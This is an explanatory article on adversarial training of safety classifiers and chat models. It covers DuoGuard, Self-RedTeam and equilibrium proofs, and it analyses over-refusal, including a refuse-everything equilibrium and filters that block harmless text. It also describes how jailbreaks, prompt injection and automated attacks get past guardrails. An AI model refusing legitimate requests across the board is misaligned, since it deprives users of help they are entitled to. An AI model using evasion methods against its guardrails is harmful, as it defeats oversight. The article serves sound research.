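# Adversarial training with a generator against a classifier: whether it finds weak points and whether it can close them all

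## What is a generator-versus-classifier game?

Adversarial training with a generator is a machine learning method in which one model, the generator or attacker, produces inputs meant to make a second model, the defender, fail. The defender trains on those inputs, then the generator looks for new failures and the cycle repeats. In the simplest case the defender is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "harmful" or "harmless". Researchers first used this kind of training to harden image classifiers and later applied it to chat models. It is unclear whether the generator finds weak points that matter, and whether enough rounds could close all of them.

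A filter for harmful messages can let through a harmful message (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). It is easy to eliminate either kind of error alone. For example, a filter that blocks everything has no false negatives, but its users would soon leave. So any claim that a filter has become harder to fool should come with the share of harmless messages it now blocks.

An adversarial example is an input that someone chooses because the defender gets it wrong, even though its correct label is clear. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard example of a panda photograph. The network labels the photograph correctly, but gives a wrong answer after someone changes the pixels very slightly, even though the two pictures look the same to a person. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define the term broadly in *Adversarial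 Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their definition covers any modified input that makes a model misbehave, so it also applies to text.

The threat model defines a fair attack by limiting what an attacker may change, see and try. For images, the usual limit is a maximum change per pixel. Without such a limit the contest is pointless, because an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half the range from black to white can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

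The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the defender fails. Some researchers instead measure the share of test scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds. The two rates can differ widely. If one attempt in 100 works and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attacks on chat models include jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. A prompt injection is an instruction that a model obeys against the wishes of those entitled to direct it. Often a third party hides it in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

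### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the version that most later work starts from. In slightly more general notation than theirs, it is

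$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of inputs that the threat model lets the attacker substitute for $x$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the permitted input on which this particular defender does worst. The outer minimum is the defender's problem: choose parameters that keep the loss low even there.

Suppose a threat has 1,000 possible wordings and a filter catches 999 of them. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the average loss over the wordings is 0.001, but the maximum is 1. The maximum matters because an attacker who can find the missed wording will use it. The formula still averages over the original inputs $x$, so a defender can achieve a low value and still fail on a few of them.

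*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports an experiment comparing training on adversarial examples with training on random noise. A network for reading handwritten digits got 89.4% of adversarial examples wrong. After training on such examples, a network of the same kind got 17.9% wrong. Two control networks, trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size, got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong, about the same as the network with no defence.

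The result is easy to derive for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an image has $n$ pixels, the weights have average size $m$, and each pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$. An attacker who changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the total by $\varepsilon m n$. Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. For a digit image of 784 pixels with weights of equal size, the attack changes the total 28 times as much as typical noise does. Training on random changes therefore almost never includes the inputs an attacker would choose.

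The min-max formula guarantees that no permitted attack works if the inner maximum is close to zero for every input. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but in practice a search procedure estimates it. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain a given attack has found the worst input.

When the search procedure is a trained generator there is a further gap. Write $G_\phi(x)$ for the attack that a generator with parameters $\phi$ produces from $x$. As long as the generator stays within the threat model,

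$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,G_\phi(x),y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

because one generator has to serve all inputs with the same parameters, and it cannot do better than a separate perfect search on each. A defender that beats its generator has brought down the left-hand side, and the right-hand side may still be large. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, accept this restriction on purpose: they think a generator of limited capacity is closer to a real attacker who cannot see the defender's parameters.

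### Three rounds of an invented game

For example, the classifier might be a filter that blocks threatening messages by looking for the words "hurt", "kill" and "attack". The generator is a language model that rewords known threats. Under the threat model, it can use any wording that a person would still read as a threat, and after each attempt it learns only whether the filter blocked the message.

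In the first round, the generator rewords "I will hurt you" as "You won't be walking home tomorrow". This contains none of the listed words, so it passes the filter. Of 100 rewordings, 70 pass, and nearly all of those predict harm without naming it. The engineers retrain the filter on the 70, labelled as threats, and it learns to flag "won't be walking" and similar phrases. When they send the same 100 messages again, 4 pass.

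Predictions no longer work, so in the second round the generator shifts towards false concern, such as "Lovely shop. Shame if it caught fire." Of 100 attempts, 55 pass the filter. Retraining teaches the filter to block "shame if", which stops these threats but also blocks "shame if it rains on Saturday". The engineers add harmless sentences like this to the training data, and the filter learns to block "shame if" only when it is next to a word for damage.

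In the third round the generator writes "Shame if you had the same luck as the place next door". Everyone on the street knows that the place next door burned down. The message contains no word for damage, and 40 of 100 such messages pass. The engineers can add "next door" to the list, but that would also block a lot of ordinary talk between neighbours. The message is now threatening because of a fact it doesn't state, and a list of words can't represent that fact. A larger model that knew about the fire might catch the threat.

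| Round | What the generator tries | New attacks that pass | Same attacks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting harm without naming it | 70 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| 2 | False concern | 55 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 3 | Allusion to a known event | 40 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

The second-to-last column shows what a real attacker would face, even though the last column looks like success every time. All these numbers are made up, including the fall from 70 to 40. Only experiments or proofs can settle whether real games show such a fall and whether it continues to zero.

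### The difference from a generative adversarial network

The game resembles a better-known one. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a way of training a model to produce realistic data such as images. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample is real. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. The objective is

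$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

so the discriminator tries to tell real from fake and the generator tries to stop it. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives a sample the probability $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the densities of real and generated data at that point. At the game's optimum the two densities are equal and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. It has become a coin flip. That is the intended result, because the engineer wants the generator and, as Wang and Yu note, can discard the discriminator afterwards.

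In adversarial training the engineer wants a working classifier, so one that ends up guessing at random is a failure. A GAN's labels record where a sample came from, so a perfect forgery leaves nothing to detect, whereas the label "threat" describes a sample's content and still applies when the threat is perfectly disguised. Goodfellow and Pouget-Abadie's proof that a GAN with enough capacity has a single optimum is therefore no reason to expect that adversarial training ends with a classifier nobody can fool.

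### From image classifiers to chat models

The subject is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to theoretical work from 1988 and to two teams who showed in 2004 that the linear classifiers in spam filters had adversarial examples. It became a large field after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that barely perceptible changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool another network trained on different data.

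Their search was slow, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This made attacks fast enough to generate anew throughout training. Mądry's team used a stronger search, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the permitted limit after each one. On handwritten digits, their defended network kept 89% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it kept 46%, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87%, against 95% for a network with ordinary training. They concluded that secure neural networks were within reach. Eight years later, Vassilev and colleagues still list adversarial training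 among the few defences that have held up, but they call designing models that resist attack without losing accuracy an open problem. Many other defences had seemed to work against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, thirteen of them in a single study.

These attacks needed no second trained model, because they were calculated afresh for each image. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a neural network to alter images so that a target classifier would get them wrong, but they kept the classifier fixed. Wang and Yu set up the full game by training the generator and classifier together, so that each adapted to the other.

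Language models came next. In 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues, used one language model to write questions that drew offensive replies from another. The defender in such a game can be a chat model or an agent instead of a classifier. Its output is then free text or a series of actions, and a judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, has to decide whether a given output is a failure. The generator writes a prompt, the defender answers, the judge scores the answer, and the score replaces the loss in the formula.

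The judge also makes errors. If it misses a harmful answer, that failure never reaches the training data. If it flags a harmless answer, the generator is rewarded for a failed attack, and the defender may learn to refuse reasonable requests. Perez and colleagues point out that lowering the judge's threshold makes it miss fewer harmful answers but flag more harmless ones. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), compared six judges on these two error rates, taking the majority vote of three expert annotators as the truth.

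The threat model is also less precise for text than for images. A small enough change to each pixel leaves an image's correct label unchanged, so a limit on the size of the change clearly defines the permitted set. Counting changed words doesn't provide a similar limit for text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and replacing all of them can preserve it. The permitted set becomes something like "every message that still contains the harmful request", which is enormous and which nobody can write down.

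### Search and repair

Each round of the game has two steps, search and repair. The search produces inputs on which the defender fails. The repair changes the defender so that it stops failing on those inputs and, ideally, on similar ones. In summarizing their work, Perez and colleagues list the repairs separately, as steps to take after the search: block phrases that recur in harmful replies, remove offensive text from the training data, add an example of good behaviour to the model's instructions, or train the model to make the harmful reply less likely.

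An attack can be good at finding a classifier's errors even if training on it doesn't fix them. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the one-step attack cut an undefended digit network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. But networks trained on one-step attacks with a large permitted change overfitted to those attacks and showed no resistance to PGD. Training with a learned generator helped more, but unevenly. On photographs of house numbers, Wang and Yu's jointly trained classifier scored 96.3% on clean images, 91.5% under the one-step attack and 38.0% under PGD.

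But a search that finds few weak points may only have been weak. In the same paper, a generator trained against an undefended CIFAR-10 network cut its accuracy from 91.6% to 6.1%, but the same generator cut the accuracy of a PGD-trained network only from 75.7% to 75.5%. The comparison is a little unfair because the generator had never trained against a hardened network. But when Wang and Yu ran PGD directly against a network hardened in the same way, its accuracy dropped to 41.2%.

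## How does a round of the game work?

*DuoGuard* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plays this game and reports its results. A large language model rewrites texts, and a small classifier tries to label them. The classifier is a guardrail model, a separate model that screens what users send to a chat model and what the chat model replies. The team presented the work again at a machine learning conference in May 2026 as *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*.

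Deng and colleagues wanted to make up for missing data. There is plenty of published text labelled harmful or harmless in English, but much less in other languages. Even in English, they note, there are few examples of harmless text on sensitive subjects, so classifiers rely on shortcuts and block too much harmless text.

### From a seed text to new training data

A round starts from seed data, a collection of labelled texts. The generator takes one seed text, its label and a target language, and writes eight new texts that are supposed to keep the label. It has separate instructions for harmful and harmless seeds. The harmless seeds are meant to limit over-refusal. With harmful seeds alone, every correction would push the classifier towards blocking more, but when the classifier blocks a harmless rewrite, it can learn from that false positive.

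Some rewrites are useless, so the team filters them. A copy of the generator saved before the game scores each rewrite for harmfulness from 1 to 5. To be kept, a rewrite of a harmful seed has to score at least 3, and a rewrite of a harmless seed at most 2. The filter also drops any rewrite whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters. Because language models sometimes decline to write harmful text, it also drops any rewrite that contains a phrase like "I cannot comply".

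The classifier then labels the remaining texts. Only the ones it gets wrong join the training set, which keeps all the seed texts and mistakes from earlier rounds. The team retrains the classifier from scratch on this larger set, because they found that more stable than updating the previous version.

Last, the generator trains by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of texts, one preferred and one not. DPO raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other, measured against the probabilities a fixed reference model gives them. In DuoGuard, the preferred text is a rewrite that fooled the classifier and passed the harmfulness check, and the other is usually a rewrite of the same seed that the classifier labelled correctly. A seed supplies no pairs if none of its rewrites fooled the classifier.

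Suppose the seed is "I will hurt you" and the target language is German. Of the eight rewrites, one is an apology for not helping and another is a friendly greeting, so the filter drops both. The classifier flags four of the other six as threats and misses two. Those two join the training set with the label "harmful", and the generator learns to prefer them to the four that failed. In the next round, the classifier has trained on both successful threats, and the generator writes more texts like them.

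On hardware comparable to Nvidia's H100 chips, one round took about 48 hours of writing, 16 hours of generator training and 10 hours of classifier training. Searching for weak points, which covers the writing and the generator training, took more than six times as long as training the classifier against them.

### How the generator moves towards the classifier's mistakes

The mathematics behind the generator's training is short. For one seed, let $q_i$ be the probability that the reference model writes text $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the newly trained generator writes it. Let $c_i$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the right label, so that its loss on the text is $\ell_i=-\log c_i$. The generator's ideal objective is to choose the $p_i$ that maximise

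$$\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first sum is the classifier's average loss on the generator's texts. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the generator matches the reference model and grows as the generator differs from it more. The number $\beta$ controls how much this divergence counts against the generator. If $\beta$ were zero, the generator's best strategy would be to write only the single most damaging text, whether or not anyone would send it.

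Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum is where the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ equals the same constant. That derivative is $\ell_i-\beta\log(p_i/q_i)-\beta$. Solving for $p_i$ gives

$$p_i \;\propto\; q_i \, \exp(\ell_i/\beta) \;=\; q_i\, c_i^{-1/\beta}$$

The new probability is the reference probability times a factor that grows with the classifier's loss. With $\beta=1$ the generator divides each reference probability by $c_i$, and with $\beta=0.5$ it divides by $c_i^2$. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

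A seed might have three possible rewrites. The reference model nearly always writes one of them, and the classifier nearly always labels it correctly. Another turns up only once in a thousand attempts, and the classifier gives its correct label a probability of only 0.01.

| Rewrite | Reference probability | Classifier's probability for the right label | New share, β = 1 | New share, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
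| Common | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Occasional | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

With $\beta=1$ the three weights are 0.909, 0.198 and 0.100, which add up to 1.207. The rare rewrite's share is $0.100/1.207$, or about 8%. With $\beta=0.5$ the rare rewrite's weight is $0.001/0.0001 = 10$, while the other two weights add up to only 1.3.

A weak point that the original model rarely hits can therefore come to dominate the generator's output. The rare rewrite overtakes the common one once $\beta$ falls below about 0.67. This makes a trained generator useful for finding weak points, because someone sampling from the original model would have to read about a thousand texts to see that rewrite once. The same effect can make the generator repeat one trick endlessly.

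Under the formula, training can only raise the probability of texts that the reference model might already write. If $q_i$ is zero, $p_i$ is zero too, however badly the classifier would do on that text.

Language models seldom give a text a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has the same effect in practice, because a text that never comes up can't enter a preference pair. If the model uses a trick once in a thousand attempts, the trick has a 0.8% chance of appearing in the eight attempts for any one seed. A full pass over the roughly two million seed texts makes some 16 million attempts, so the trick would appear about 16,000 times. A trick that the model uses once in a billion attempts would probably not appear at all.

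The formula describes perfect training, which DuoGuard's actual training only approximates. Deng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, and at that value the formula would give the rare rewrite almost the whole share. But their generator made only one pass through the pairs, with a very low learning rate, so it presumably stopped well short of that. The pairs also record only whether the classifier was wrong, so a text that barely fooled it counts as much as one that fooled it completely. The team assumes perfect training when proving that the game converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own.

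### When rewriting changes the label

Each rewrite keeps the label of the original sentence, on the assumption that a rewritten threat is still a threat. If the generator turns "I will hurt you" into "I hope you get home safely", the classifier correctly labels the new sentence harmless. But the copied label is still "harmful", a mismatch called label drift, so the correct answer counts as a mistake. If the sentence reaches the training set, the classifier learns to block kind wishes.

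The generator's objective rewards label drift, where a rewrite changes the text's correct label. A good classifier might give the copied label "harmful" a probability of 0.01 on that sentence, the same value as for the rare rewrite in the table. The update formula has no term that distinguishes a real weak point in the classifier from a text whose label has changed.

Because the game collects only the classifier's apparent mistakes, wrong labels are much more common among the collected texts than among all the rewrites. Suppose the generator rewrites 1,000 threats, 50 of them become harmless, and the classifier is right about 98% of both kinds. It misses 19 of the 950 real threats. It also correctly passes 49 of the 50 harmless texts, but the game counts these as mistakes because they are still labeled as threats. Of the 68 texts collected, 72% have the wrong label, compared with 5% of all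 the rewrites. If the classifier were right 99.5% of the time, the share would rise to 91%, because it would make fewer real mistakes while the number of false ones would stay about the same.

The harmfulness score is DuoGuard's main protection against wrong labels. If it removed nine in ten of the drifted texts in this example, the share of wrong labels would fall from 72% to about 20%. The generator's training adds another safeguard. When all the correctly labelled rewrites of a seed fooled the classifier, the team can use a rewrite whose harmfulness score no longer fits its label as the dispreferred text. This teaches the generator not to fool the classifier by writing text that no longer fits its label.

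But the score comes from a language model that also misses some threats. A scoring model without information about the fire would give a harmless rating to the invented threat about having the same luck as the place next door, and the filter would discard the message as label drift. DuoGuard can therefore collect a disguised threat only if the classifier misses it and the scoring model catches it. Threats that both miss are probably among the most dangerous, and they never reach the training set.

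Deng and colleagues give an example that could be either a hole in the classifier or label drift. The seed is a crude English insult about people who know nothing. One German rewrite is a fluent sentence about arrogant idiots who claim to know everything, but the system instead selected a garbled sentence about stink bugs for training. Deng and colleagues argue that real messages are often ungrammatical, and that such examples make the classifier better at handling noise. That is plausible, but the stink bug sentence may not insult anybody, in which case the classifier was right to pass it. Native speakers could check for this problem by reading a sample of the collected texts and counting the wrong labels.

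Some labels may be doubtful before any rewriting. Three people labeled each item in BeaverTails, one source of the seed data, and the team counted a prompt as harmful if any one of them had called it unsafe. This rule is cautious, and rewrites of borderline prompts inherit the labels it produces.

### The models and the data

The classifier started as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small multilingual language model with half a billion parameters. Deng and colleagues replaced its last layer so that it outputs twelve probabilities, one for each kind of harm, such as violent crime, self-harm or invasion of privacy. In the tests, it classified a text as unsafe if the highest of the twelve exceeded a threshold, for example 0.5. The generator was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to stop it from refusing requests.

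For seed data the team combined dozens of public collections. They included medical and legal questions as harmless examples with alarming words in them. In a collection of posts by suicidal people, they cut back the number of texts containing "kill" or "suicide", so that the classifier wouldn't simply learn those words, as the invented threat filter did. The collection was very uneven by language, and the first round of the game shifted the balance:

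| Language | Seed texts | Share of seed data | Share of first-round synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,679,516 | 81.4% | 13% |
| French | 183,919 | 8.9% | 27% |
| Spanish | 107,052 | 5.2% | 24% |
| German | 92,793 | 4.5% | 35% |

The *DuoGuard* page on Hugging Face, where the team released its data and models, lists 1.12 million synthetic texts from the first round and 2.2 million seed texts, slightly more than the paper reports. About a third of the training set was therefore synthetic after one round.

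### How much the game added

Deng and colleagues measured the classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

and researchers usually multiply it by 100. If a test contains 100 harmful texts and a filter flags 80 of them along with 40 harmless ones, its precision is 67%, its recall 80% and its F1 score 73. The formula ignores the harmless texts that the filter correctly lets through, so the score doesn't reveal what share of harmless messages the filter blocks. On a test where half the texts are harmful, a filter that blocks everything scores 67.

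The team used six benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled test texts, and translated four of them from English into the other three languages. In English, DuoGuard averaged 74.9. Two models of roughly similar size, Meta's 1-billion-parameter LlamaGuard3 and Google's 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, averaged 45.2 and 43.1. The next best model after DuoGuard was the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard3, with 63.4.

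| English benchmark | DuoGuard (0.5B) | LlamaGuard3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 |

DuoGuard averaged between 71.9 and 73.9 in the other three languages. It took 16.47 milliseconds per text, compared with 58.88 for the larger LlamaGuard3. DuoGuard was therefore about 3.6 times as fast, though the paper's summary gives 4.5.

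DuoGuard's lead over LlamaGuard3 is real but uneven across benchmarks. Its seed data include the training portions of ToxicChat and BeaverTails. The team removed any test texts, but DuoGuard was still trained on similar material with labels from the same sources. On the four benchmarks other than these two, DuoGuard led by 73.3 to 64.1. Without RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text in many languages, LlamaGuard3 was slightly ahead on the other three, by 69.3 to 67.2.

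A classifier's score in a product comparison depends partly on how well its definition of harm matches the test's. In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on texts they built from the written policies of eight fields, from finance to social media. LlamaGuard3 scored 82 on cybersecurity and 14 on code generation. A new classifier can therefore beat it by a lot or lose to it badly, depending on the test.

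The same classifier trained on the seed data alone is a fairer baseline for measuring the game's effect. It averaged 63.3, level with the large LlamaGuard3 and 18 points above the small one. So the team's careful collection of public data accounts for more than half of DuoGuard's 30-point lead over the small LlamaGuard3. One round of the game then raised the average to 70.8.

That gain depended heavily on selection. When the team trained on all the generated texts instead of the selected mistakes, the average reached only 64.1. This is good evidence that the gain didn't come simply from having more text in French, German and Spanish. It is less clear which part of the selection helped, because the larger set contained texts that the classifier already labelled correctly and probably also more texts with wrong labels. A test that applied only the harmfulness filter, or only the selection of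 mistakes, would separate the two effects.

The 7.5-point gain in the first round also can't be evidence that training the generator helps. The published algorithm trains the generator at the end of each round, so the first gain came from sorting the rewrites of an ordinary language model, not yet trained against the classifier, by whether they fooled it.

A trained attacker could have helped only from the second round on. By then the four languages' scores had become similar, with Spanish and German improving the most. The finished model's averages, between 71.9 and 74.9 depending on the language, are one to four points above the first-round figure, if the team averaged both in the same way. Some of this later gain may come from the additional selected text. Running the second round twice, once with the trained generator and once with the original, would isolate the attacker's contribution,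 but Deng and colleagues report no such comparison.

The texts that fooled the half-billion-parameter classifier were evidently good training material for other models too. The team trained two others on the same data. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 76.2 in English, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 75.7. The small LlamaGuard3, which has the same base as that Llama model, scored 45.2. Tripling the classifier's size added only 1.3 points in English.

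### Fixed tests and live attackers

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, tested DuoGuard on a wider set of benchmarks alongside their own filter, which learns only from harmless text. They report the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful text a higher danger score than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. On RTP-LX, DuoGuard scored 0.99 in each of its four training languages but 0.83 in Russian, which the game didn't cover. It scored 0.68 on JailbreakBench, a set of requests for testing jailbreaks, and 0.54 on violations of rules for writing code.

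Ganguly and colleagues also measured false alarms. To catch 95% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, DuoGuard would have to block 99% of the harmless texts in the comparison. On OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, the figure was 44%. The harmless texts came from the same sources used to train Ganguly and colleagues' own filter, which gives that filter an advantage over DuoGuard but doesn't explain why DuoGuard did so much better on one benchmark than on another. The weak spots suggest that the game improved the classifier mainly on the kinds of text in its seed data.

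All of these benchmarks are fixed lists of texts that weren't chosen because DuoGuard fails on them, so a score reflects the average case rather than the worst. An adaptive attack, which someone builds or trains against the finished defence, would be a harder test. Kang and colleagues came closer to this when they tested 19 guardrails. They started from a few known ways of misleading a guardrail, such as distracting it with an unrelated reasoning task, and used automated search to refine the attack text in response to a model's answers. All 19 remained vulnerable. They included LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma but not DuoGuard, so the fact that DuoGuard beats those two on fixed lists is little evidence of how well it would resist such attacks.

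Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address every risk from adversarial attacks. They report F1 scores for each round, but not the share of fresh rewrites that fooled the classifier, which was the measure used in the invented threat game. They could measure this with fairly little work by freezing the finished classifier, training a new generator against it, and having people check how many of the successful rewrites are still harmful.

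## What does an equilibrium of the game guarantee?

Another way to judge the game is by what would be true of the defender if training had run to its end. Theorems about this end state describe a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. According to some of them, a defender there is safe against every prompt.

In a small version of the game, an attacker sends a chat assistant either a harmful or a harmless request. The assistant can't tell them apart, so it has to answer everything or refuse everything. The table gives the assistant's score. The attacker's score is the negative of the assistant's, which makes the game zero-sum.

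| | Assistant answers | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends a harmful request | −1 | 0 |
| Attacker sends a harmless request | +1 | 0 |

If the assistant answers, the attacker does best with the harmful request. Refusing then raises the assistant's score from −1 to 0. This is an equilibrium because neither player can now gain by changing its choice alone. Answering would return the assistant to −1, and the attacker would still score 0 with a harmless request. The assistant is perfectly safe in this equilibrium, but it never helps anyone.

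### Why no prompt can beat the defender

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, proved a general result for Self-RedTeam, a system in which one language model alternates between writing attacks and answering them. The attacker $A$ writes a prompt $x$, the defender $D$ gives an answer $a$, and a judge scores the pair. The score $r(x,a)$ is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. A plain refusal always scores 0. The players' objective is

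$$\min_A \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)\big]$$

The theorem holds that at any Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

To prove this, let $V$ be the defender's average score at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategies. The defender could score 0 against any attacker by refusing every prompt, so $V$ must be at least 0. The attacker could send one prompt repeatedly, so no single prompt can push the defender's score below $V$. Every prompt therefore earns the defender at least 0, whereas an unsafe answer would earn −1.

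The last step works if the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But language models usually pick their answers partly at random, in which case the argument shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a model answers a question about medicines with a helpful answer worth +1 60% of the time and a dangerous one worth -1 40% of the time. Its average is 0.2, which meets the condition. The defender would score better on this question by always giving the helpful answer, but it gains nothing from doing so if the attacker never asks the question. This can't happen for requests where no safe answer scores above 0, because any chance of an unsafe answer would make the average negative.

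*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closed the loophole with a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best reply to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends. A best reply includes only the highest-scoring answers available, and these score at least as well as a refusal. So every answer the defender might give is safe.

This proof is valid, but it does not depend on the attacker. The result follows directly from requiring the defender to answer every prompt as well as possible, and it gives no reason to think that training against one particular attacker produces such a defender. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium generally cannot be reached for large language models, and they approximate it by training each player in turn while the other stays fixed.

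### What the safety theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues use their theorem to motivate their design, but they concede that training may not reach a perfect equilibrium. Players who keep adapting to each other's last move can repeat the same cycle of moves without settling. For example, if a guard can watch only one of two doors, the burglar tries the other one, the guard moves there, and the burglar goes back to the first. In equilibrium, both choose a door at random, but they never reach that point by reacting to each other's last move.

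The proof also assumes the attacker can switch to any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker is a language model that rewords a given request, and, as in DuoGuard, training penalises it for drifting from a reference model. If the attacker can't write a certain prompt, the defender can fail on it without giving either player a reason to change. The guarantee from an equilibrium between two real networks therefore covers only the prompts that attacker can write.

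"Safe" in the theorem means that the judge scored the answer as safe. Self-RedTeam's judge was WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. If WildGuard misclassifies a harmful answer as harmless, the defender can keep giving that answer at equilibrium.

The game that Liu and colleagues trained also differs from the one in the theorem. To limit over-refusal, they added points for answering harmless prompts and deducted points for refusing them. If the harm and refusal terms have equal weight, a harmful answer and a refusal both score 0 when the judge considers the prompt harmless. The theorem's proof relies on every unsafe answer scoring below a refusal, so it doesn't carry over to the trained game.

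### When the rounds provably converge

Deng and colleagues went further than Liu and colleagues in one respect, proving that DuoGuard's rounds of training lead to an equilibrium under certain conditions. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) had already claimed convergence for a game between two language models with a constraint that kept the attacks diverse.

Deng and colleagues' proof treats the generator and the classifier as probability distributions, where the generator can set the probability of each text separately and the classifier can do the same for each text's label. Under these conditions, the shape of the objective guarantees an equilibrium, and each round shrinks the distance to it by at least a fixed factor. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many texts, that each text's probability of appearing stays above some minimum, and that the classifier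 never gives a label a probability below some minimum $\gamma$.

A neural network can't correct its output on one text in isolation, because changing its weights also changes its output on other texts. Its loss also no longer has the convenient shape.

The theorem also needs a suitable $\beta$, the number that controls how closely the generator stays to its reference model. With a small $\beta$, the generator reacts strongly to small changes in the classifier, and the rounds may never settle. The bound on this reaction in the proof contains the factor

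$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\gamma^{-1-1/\beta}$$

With two labels, $\gamma$ is at most ½. The team set $\beta$ to 0.01 in its experiments, so the factor is at least $100 \times 2^{101}$, which is more than $10^{32}$. The real reaction may be far weaker than the bound allows, but the proof gives no reason to expect convergence at that setting.

Even at equilibrium, DuoGuard's classifier would be wrong about some texts. It would give each text a probability of being labeled "harmful", based on how often the generator produces that text from harmful and from harmless seeds. If a text came from harmful seeds three times as often as from harmless ones, that probability would be 75%. No classifier could make a better estimate from those data.

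### Refusing everything can also be an equilibrium

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, object that the safety theorem doesn't distinguish a useful defender from a useless one. In the small game above, an ideal assistant would learn to tell the two requests apart, refusing the harmful one and answering the harmless one. But if the attacker sends only harmful requests, this assistant and one that refuses everything both score 0. Both are at equilibrium, and training on the score favors neither.

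La Malfa and colleagues show that the same thing happens in the general game. If the attacker concentrates on prompts for which no answer scores higher than a refusal, then refusing everything is a best reply for the defender. The attacker can't push the score of a defender that always refuses below 0, so it also has nothing to gain by changing its strategy.

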